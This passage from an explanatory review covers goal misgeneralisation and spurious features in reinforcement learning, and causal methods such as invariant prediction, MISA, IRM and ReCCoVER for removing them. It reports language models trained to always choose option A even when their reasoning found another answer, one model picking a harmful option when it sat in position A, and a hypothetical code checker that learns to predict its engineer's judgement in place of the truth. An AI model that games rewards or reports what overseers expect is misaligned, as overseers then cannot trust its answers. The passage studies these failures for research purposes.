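At the start of the second stage, a red diamond already has a value of 2 because it is red. It needs only 2 more points, one of which goes to red. The agent ends up valuing a red cross at 5 and a red diamond at 4, so it should choose the red cross, its old goal, in about 73% of the episodes in which it reaches either object. If shapes were twice as salient as colours, they would receive 80% of each increase in value.

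In the full model, training on one feature can also change the value of another. The model has 57 fitted constants for all 298 agents, whereas each agent's network has 4.8 million parameters. It predicted preferences better than the alternatives, including a version that used only the last goal. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it still predicted the preferences of those with two. But a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so order accounts for only a small part of the differences. The study used one type of network, one training algorithm and one random seed per agent.

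### Language models and the position of the answer

Language models can also learn an unintended rule from correct examples. In 2022, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher ten examples of arithmetic problems. Each had exactly two unknown numbers, and the model had to ask the user for their values. When a new problem had no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher still asked a question before answering, for instance what 6 was.

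*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) produced a similar effect with reinforcement learning. The researchers turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained ten models with up to 14 billion parameters. The correct answer was always option A for one group of models and could be in any position for the other. Both groups received a reward for choosing the correct option and for using the required format. The reward was accurate for every question, but a model in the first group could earn it without solving the problems.

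The test used 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters chose A in 26% of cases after ordinary training and 94% after training on questions whose correct answer was always A. Its accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Some models were less affected, including the larger Qwen2.5 models. Size alone did not explain the difference, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was affected much more than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

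The affected models may have kept their mathematical ability. Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters often worked out the correct number and then chose A anyway. A language model used as a judge found this mismatch in 66% of Qwen2.5's answers, compared with 6% after ordinary training. A simpler check, which compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, gave rates of 19% and 0%. The estimates differ, but both show a clear increase.

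The habit also spread to other tasks. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and logic, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 77% of the time, up from 27%. In a single test with a moral choice, it selected a harmful option in 84% of attempts when that option was A and never when it was B, so it had learned to favor a position rather than harm. After 200 more training steps with random positions, some models recovered almost completely, but in two of its three training runs this model still chose A on about 84% of the 50 questions.

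Mishra and colleagues describe this as goal misgeneralisation. It fits Shah and colleagues' definition reasonably well, because some models clearly retained the ability to solve the problems. It fits Langosco and colleagues' definition less well. "Always choose A" is about the simplest possible fixed rule, and it would probably explain the models' behaviour better than a goal would. A CoinRun agent has to adapt its movements to each new level to reach the end, whereas a model can choose A regardless of the question.

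### Selecting among policies a model already has

A language model has already learned many behaviours before reinforcement learning begins, so this training may change which behaviours it uses more than it changes the behaviours themselves. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model to demonstrate this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They first trained the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to imitate two characters. Alice answered questions correctly when they were labelled "A" and refused the same questions when they were labelled "B", while Bob did the opposite. After this stage, the model imitated each character about half the time.

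The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. The model learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A but fell from 40% to 0% on label B. Training on label B had the reverse effect. The model could still answer the same questions when they had the other label, so it had not forgotten the answers.

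Their mathematical model explains why. Suppose a model is a mixture of fixed policies with weights w_i, and policy i earns an average reward r_i in training. If the weights come from a softmax function of adjustable numbers η_i, gradient ascent changes these numbers at the rate

dη_i/dt = w_i (r_i − R)

where R is the average reward of the whole mixture. Policies that earn less than the maximum eventually disappear. If two policies both earn the maximum, the one that started with the larger weight grows faster.

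A shortcut can come to dominate the intended policy even when both earn the same reward in training, if the shortcut starts with more weight. Suppose the shortcut starts with a weight of 0.3, the intended policy with 0.1, and a useless policy that earns nothing with 0.6. Solving the equations shows that by the time the useless policy has fallen to 1%, the shortcut has 95% and the intended policy 4%. The shortcut's lead over the intended policy has grown from 3:1 to 24:1.

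The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can select a policy in this way, but not how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers deliberately installed both policies. They found the same basic pattern with several other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and with two sets of questions in place of the labels. They acknowledge that their construction may not closely resemble natural failures.

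### What carries over from small agents

In both small agents and language models, the reward cannot distinguish between two policies that earn the same reward on all the training data. Both can also keep a skill but use it for the wrong purpose, or not use it at all. Their earlier training can influence which policy they adopt, as in the maze agents with two goals and the model that started with two characters.

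The numbers and preferences found in maze and grid-world agents do not carry over to language models. The share of exceptions needed to correct a goal varied tenfold even between simple grid worlds. Nobody has measured it in the language-model experiments, which tested only answers that were always at A or in a random position. A preference for shapes is also weak evidence of how a model handles text. Maze agents start with random networks, whereas a language model may already know how to solve the task before its first reward. That ability may help some models resist the shortcut, but it was not enough to protect the affected Llama model.

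### Wrong goals and faulty rewards

Goal misgeneralisation differs from exploiting a faulty reward, often called reward hacking or specification gaming. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the term "goal misspecification" for cases in which the training objective does not accurately capture what its designers want. An agent may then behave badly because it pursues that objective successfully. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was correct, since the agent received it only for collecting the coin.

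Langosco and colleagues suggest a practical test based on the reward used in training. An agent that exploits a faulty reward scores highly on it, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly. Suppose a designer wants the cart to deliver goods to the bay but rewards it for reaching the sign. After someone moves the sign, the cart follows it and still collects full reward, so the reward is at fault. If the reward was always for reaching the bay, the same journey earns nothing, and the cart has learned the wrong goal. By this test, the models that always chose A are not exploiting a faulty reward, despite the words "reward hacking" in the study's title, because they score poorly on the same reward once the positions vary.

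The two problems can occur together, and they are harder to tell apart when the reward comes from a fallible judge. Friedl and colleagues consider an AI system that learns to say whether computer code is correct, with an engineer checking its answers. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, the faulty reward teaches every fully capable system to reproduce the engineer's judgement, including the mistakes. If the engineer is always right during training but would miss subtle errors in harder code, training may produce either a system that reports what it believes or one that predicts what the engineer would say. On the harder code, the engineer would still score the second system highly, but it would score poorly if its answers were checked against the truth.

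## What can remove the dependence, and what must be assumed?

If the designer knows that the panel on the cart's track is spurious, the simplest remedy is to crop it out of the image. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CausalPPO, a variant of PPO that ignores spurious features by construction. On versions of CartPole with an added spurious feature, it reduced the performance gap by 99.8% to 100%, so removal works when someone knows which feature is spurious.

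Advantage-based scores and minimax-regret training can discourage the dependence without identifying the variable responsible. Identifying it is harder, and other methods attempt this by comparing environments, testing which variables affect which, or changing a feature and observing how the agent responds. These methods rely on different assumptions, and not all of them work when the variable is a lagged copy of another.

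### Invariant causal prediction

The relation between a quantity and its direct causes should stay the same when something else in the system changes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical procedure. In its linear form, it assumes that the target Y satisfies

Y = μ + Xγ + ε

in every environment, where X contains the candidate variables, μ is a constant and the weights γ are nonzero only for the true causes. The noise ε must be independent of the causes and have the same distribution everywhere. The distribution of X may change in any way.

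The procedure has three steps:

1. For each subset of the variables, regress the target on that subset in each environment.
2. Reject the subset if the best weights or the size of the remaining error differ significantly between environments.
3. Keep only the variables that appear in every subset that passed.

If each test wrongly rejects a valid subset with probability at most α, the result contains no false cause with probability at least 1 − α. This is because the true set of causes passes its test with at least that probability, and when it does, the third step removes everything outside it. The experimenter doesn't need to know what changed between the environments, but no intervention may act on the target itself, and hidden common causes need separate treatment.

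The guarantee does not rule out omissions. With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty subset passes and the procedure returns no causes.

### Linear MISA on the three-variable example

Zhang and colleagues built their linear version of MISA (model-irrelevance state abstraction) on this procedure. The algorithm first searches for the causes of the reward. It then searches for the causes of each found variable's next value, and repeats this step until no new variables appear. This is meant to collect all causal ancestors of the reward, which are enough for optimal control.

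In their three-variable example, x₁ and x₂ each change by random noise, and x₃ is a noisy copy of the previous x₂. All three variables start out independent with variance 1, and the data come from one step later. Each noise term has variance 1, except that environment A raises the variance of ε₁ to 4, B does the same for ε₂, and C for ε₃. The table gives an original calculation of the error variance that remains when each subset of the variables is used to predict a reward of x₁ + x₂.

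| Variables used | A | B | C | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 4 | No |
| x₁ | 2 | 5 | 2 | No |
| x₂ | 5 | 2 | 2 | No |
| x₃ | 6.5 | 6.5 | 3.8 | No |
| x₁, x₃ | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.8 | No |
| x₂, x₃ | 5 | 2 | 2 | No |
| x₁, x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Two subsets pass, and x₁ and x₂ are the only variables in both. The copy drops out.

The next target is the future value of x₁. Every subset now fails, because environment A changed ε₁ and so intervened on the target. Leaving A out solves this, but requires knowing that A is the one to exclude. In B and C, x₁ has the same distribution, so the empty subset passes and the search finds no causes, not even the present value of x₁. The same happens with x₂ once B is left out. The search ends with the correct variables, x₁ and x₂, but only because the reward depends directly on both. In CartPole, the reward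 does not depend directly on the velocities, so the later searches would have to find them.

Zhang and colleagues ran the algorithm on data from their own three environments, and it also selected x₁ and x₂. Their pseudo-code skips any variable it has already selected, so it would stop too early in a case like CartPole, but the accompanying text describes the full search.

Each search tests 2ⁿ subsets of n variables, which is 8 for three variables and about a million for 20. This makes the method impractical for images with thousands of pixels. Each search must also use a lower error rate, α/n, to keep the overall rate at α. The method also assumes that the reward and the next state are linear functions of the variables, but the cart's reward, which is 1 at the bay and 0 elsewhere, is not.

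### What the environments have to vary

Zhang and colleagues prove that linear MISA can identify the ancestors if the training environments meet the conditions of Peters and colleagues for each ancestor. Lyle summarises these conditions as requiring either an intervention on each variable in at least one environment or a particular kind of intervention on all variables at once.

An intervention on an ancestor, such as making the cart's wheels slip more often, changes the value function that the agent is supposed to learn. But if the designer changes only the panel and the controller ignores it, positions and rewards have the same distribution in every environment, so the empty subset passes and the search selects no variables. Lyle therefore allows interventions on ancestors during training, but only for selecting the variables. The agent can then learn its values in environments with the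 normal dynamics. Changing only the starting states would preserve the dynamics, but each run would provide just one transition from the chosen starting value.

Lyle also sketches a version that needs interventions only on the variables that are not ancestors. It returns the largest set with an invariant predictor, instead of the variables common to all passing sets. Returning the largest set makes sense if the set must predict its own next values as well as the reward. Suppose the panel shows the cart's previous position in one environment and always shows 5 in another. The position changes by the same rule in both environments but the panel doesn't, so any set that includes the panel fails.

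The two rules treat an untested variable in opposite ways. If the panel shows 5 throughout training, the original rule drops it because a smaller set passes, while the largest-set rule keeps it. The data cannot determine which rule is right; this is the converse of the identifiability result. Keeping a constant variable can fail, as in Lyle's counterexample, but so can dropping one. If the cart has a brake that was always off in training, the brake's setting was constant, but it matters once someone switches the brake on.

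A single environment has a similar limitation. On the track, the rule that copies the position to the panel is as regular as the rule that moves the cart, and the data don't show that one is permanent and the other likely to change. The slips may show that the panel is unnecessary, but only if there are enough of them and the agent can see its position clearly.

### A version for images

Pixels are not separate causes, so Zhang and colleagues also developed a version of MISA that learns the abstraction with neural networks. One encoder, φ, turns the image into a code for the state that all environments share. Another encodes whatever is specific to each environment. A shared dynamics model predicts the next state code from the present one and the action, and a decoder combines it with the predicted environment-specific code to reconstruct the next image. A reward model works from the state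 code alone. Finally, a classifier tries to tell from the state code which environment the image came from. Training minimises

J = J_D + α_R J_R − α_C H

where J_D is the error in the reconstructed image, J_R is the error in the reward, and H is the entropy of the classifier's output, which is high when the classifier is unsure. The constants α_R and α_C set the balance. The classifier itself trains to recognise the environment, so the encoder and the classifier are adversaries.

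Suppose the panel runs one step late in one training environment and five steps late in the other. A cart at position 8 with a 3 on the panel must then come from the second environment. If the state code contained both numbers, the classifier could use them to tell the environments apart, so training pushes the encoder to drop the panel number. But the classifier could not easily tell them apart from the panel number alone either, because both panels show similar ranges of numbers. Only the reward and dynamics models push the encoder to keep the position rather than the panel number.

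The adversary can also push the encoder to discard useful information. If the agent spends more time near the bay in one environment than in others, its position indicates which environment it is in, so the encoder is trained to discard position. Lyle notes that a policy may visit different states in different environments, particularly early in training.

There is a bound on how badly a learned dynamics model can do in a new environment:

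average error ≤ δ + 2L · W

Here δ is the largest average error in the training environment, L measures how sharply the dynamics can change between similar codes, and W is the distance between the distributions of codes in the two environments. If δ is 0.1, L is 1 and W is 0.2, the error is at most 0.5. The bound explains why an invariant code helps, but nobody can measure W before seeing the new environment.

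MISA generalised better than ordinary training in the published tests, but it still needs varied environments. When Lyle trained it on images with a single background colour, its encoding of the images appeared to include the background.

### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposed a more general method, IRM. It looks for a representation φ and a single set of weights w that give low total error, where w must be the best choice for φ in each training environment separately.

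In the cart-pole experiment, for example, the scaled copy equaled the true component in the first training environment and was twice as large in the second. If the representation keeps only the copy, the best weight for recovering the component is 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second, which violates the condition. If it keeps only the slightly noisy reading of the component, the best weight is 0.99 in both. IRM should therefore select the reading, even though the copy has no noise.

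In practice, the condition is too hard to enforce exactly, so programs add a penalty for violating it. Several papers have found problems with the method:

- *Invariant Risk Minimization* itself guarantees success only for linear representations, and the number of environments must grow in proportion to the number of parameters in the representation. Two environments were often enough in its experiments, but it has no guarantee for nonlinear models.
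- *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs a nonlinear predictor that agrees with the best invariant one on all but a share p of the observations. The variance of its error rate between environments is at most p²/4, or 0.000025 for p = 0.01, so a penalty on such differences barely registers the remaining dependence.
- Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show that the practical form can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems, and can then generalise worse than ordinary training. They also found it extremely fragile to sampling, so limited data makes these failures worse.

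The last two criticisms concern prediction in general. In reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues found IRM very brittle to tune.

### Perturbing hidden common causes

*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) starts from a different kind of correlation. A self-driving car usually meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic by night. The sun and human activity, which the car does not observe, influence both brightness and traffic, but brightness does not cause traffic. A car that has learned this pattern may fail when a special event fills the roads at night.

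Robust reinforcement learning prepares an agent for the worst case within a set of possible environments, which usually differ by small, unstructured disturbances. Ding and colleagues vary the hidden cause instead. In their robust state-confounded decision process, each part of the next state depends on the present state, the action and a hidden variable c. The agent maximises its return under the worst distribution of c within a given distance of the normal one. Assuming rewards between 0 and 1 over T steps, they prove that in some tasks the standard robust policy's worst-case return is at least T/8 lower than that of the optimal policy for their process, however large the set of disturbances used to train the standard policy.

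Their algorithm, RSC-SAC, cannot change c directly, so it edits the training data. It picks one variable i in an observation and replaces its value with that from another observation, chosen to maximise

(difference in variable i)² / (sum of squared differences in the other variables)

A learned model with a sparse causal graph then predicts the reward and next state for the edited observation. In eight simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, ordinary SAC earned 8% to 81% of its normal reward when the correlation changed, while RSC-SAC earned 61% to 104% of that normal level. In the original environments, RSC-SAC earned at least 92% of it. Performance dropped sharply in both the original and changed environments when the algorithm edited more than 80% of the data. The researchers tested only low-dimensional states, and note that the swaps can also break real causal relations.

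A lagged copy fits this approach poorly. The copy and the present state share a cause, the previous state, but the agent has observed that state, and changing a hidden variable would not alter the copying rule. The swaps might help a little. If the cart is at position 8 with a 7 on the panel, the formula tends to select other observations at position 8, such as one with an 8 on the panel after a slip. It would hardly ever pair position 8 with a 2, as a frozen panel can.

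### Learning which variables affect which

*Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that needs only one environment. For each pair of variables, the method tests whether one variable's current value helps predict the other's next value, given the action and all other current values. If it does not, the dynamics model leaves out that connection. With 20 variables, this takes about 400 tests.

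The method assumes that the agent observes the full state, that variables do not affect each other within a time step, and that their next values are independent given the present state and action. It also assumes that every variable depends on its own previous value, which is not true of a lagged copy. The data must contain cases in which the variables differ, but in the corridor example the position completely determines the copy, so the test has no such cases to compare.

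In two simulated environments, the causal model was about as accurate in unfamiliar states as in familiar ones. Models that used every variable for every prediction lost 60% to 90% of their accuracy in some of the complex settings.

On the cart's track, the test would show that the panel does not help to predict the next position, so freezing the panel would not affect the dynamics model. But the method would keep the panel, because the cart's movements change it and the method keeps every variable that the agent's actions can influence, in case a later task needs it. The model that predicts rewards therefore receives the panel number and may depend on it. MISA avoids this by starting from the reward.

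*Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Tomar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applies invariant causal prediction within one environment by treating each policy as a separate environment. Different policies lead to different distributions of states and actions, while the dynamics stay the same. In a small linear task with data from three policies, the method estimated a transition probability faster and more stably than standard estimation. It needs policies that behave differently, so data from a converged agent alone would be of little use.

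### Discarding what the agent cannot influence

Another group of methods keeps only what the agent's actions affect. Efroni and colleagues used this idea so that the amount of data needed for learning depends on the number of latent states rather than the size of the images.

A lagged copy violates these methods' assumption that the irrelevant variables evolve independently of the agent, because the panel number depends on earlier actions. Some of the methods may even favour the copy, because they learn what to keep by predicting an earlier action from the observations before and after it, a technique called inverse dynamics. Suppose the cart starts at position 5, takes two random actions and is back at 5. Judging by position alone, the first action could have been left or right, but if the panel shows 6, it must have been right. Keeping the panel number therefore makes the prediction more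 accurate.

Newer work still makes this assumption. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (2025) learns the controllable state from recordings that do not include the actions, but still requires the noise to evolve independently of them. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) also separates controllable from uncontrollable variables, but keeps the uncontrollable ones because they can affect the reward. It uses the separation to learn more efficiently. Under both papers' definitions, the panel is a controllable variable.

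### Changing one feature at a time

A designer can also test a finished agent before using it. The simplest test is to keep the cart where it is, set the panel to different numbers and check whether the chosen action changes. A change shows that the agent relies on the panel, but not that this reduces its reward.

*ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) also checks for harm. It selects critical states, where the agent's value estimate is higher than in any state it can reach next. From each one, it creates alternative environments by setting a single feature to an unusual value. The agent may do badly in these environments because the change made the task impossible, so the method also runs policies that learned the task from different subsets of the features. It reports a problem only if one of these policies does much better than the agent.

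In one test, a taxi had to deliver a passenger whose description usually matched the destination. The researchers trained an agent to rely on the description by scrambling the destination during training. ReCCoVER found a problem in 4 of the 16 critical states it examined, the four where the taxi should drop off a passenger. After the researchers retrained the agent to use the destination once the passenger was on board, ReCCoVER found no problems.

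In another test, an agent at a traffic light simply followed the car in front. ReCCoVER detected this when that car drove through a red light. The agent still had to take the car into account to avoid hitting it, so whether a feature is misleading can depend on the state.

Gajcin and Dusparic describe their work as exploratory. They deliberately trained the faulty agents, chose by hand which feature subsets to compare (4 of a possible 32 for the taxi) and interpreted the results themselves. The choice of critical states can also hide errors. On the cart's track, values rise all the way to the bay, so the method would examine little more than position 9 and could miss an agent that turns round at position 3. Changing one feature at a time can miss a dependence too. If three panels showed the same number and the agent followed the majority, changing any one of them would have no effect.

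### The cost of removing an informative copy

Methods that select variables all work best when the agent can see the true state. In the wind-turbine example, the agent has only a noisy gauge and an exact copy of the previous wind strength. The best weight on the gauge alone is 4.42 if the wind has variance 1, but 5.02 if it has variance 4, because the gauge's noise then matters less. Even the gauge's relation to the value would therefore differ between two sites with these winds, and invariant causal prediction would reject every subset of variables.

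If only the copy changes between environments, the gauge does pass the test and the copy does not. Dropping the copy then raises the error in the original environment from 2.63 to 4.42. Keeping it at full weight gives an error of 13.85 wherever the copy has become independent of the wind. If this happens in a share q of cases, the two choices are equally good when

2.63(1 − q) + 13.85q = 4.42

which gives q ≈ 0.16. Below that share, an agent that drops the copy does worse on average than one that relies on it fully, and a smaller weight on the copy would do better than either. Methods that demand invariance do not take q into account. They remove the copy even if it almost never fails.

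Observing the state more accurately reduces the increase in error from removing the copy. With a second gauge of the same quality and independent noise, the error without the copy would be 2.40, slightly lower than the 2.63 with one gauge and the copy.
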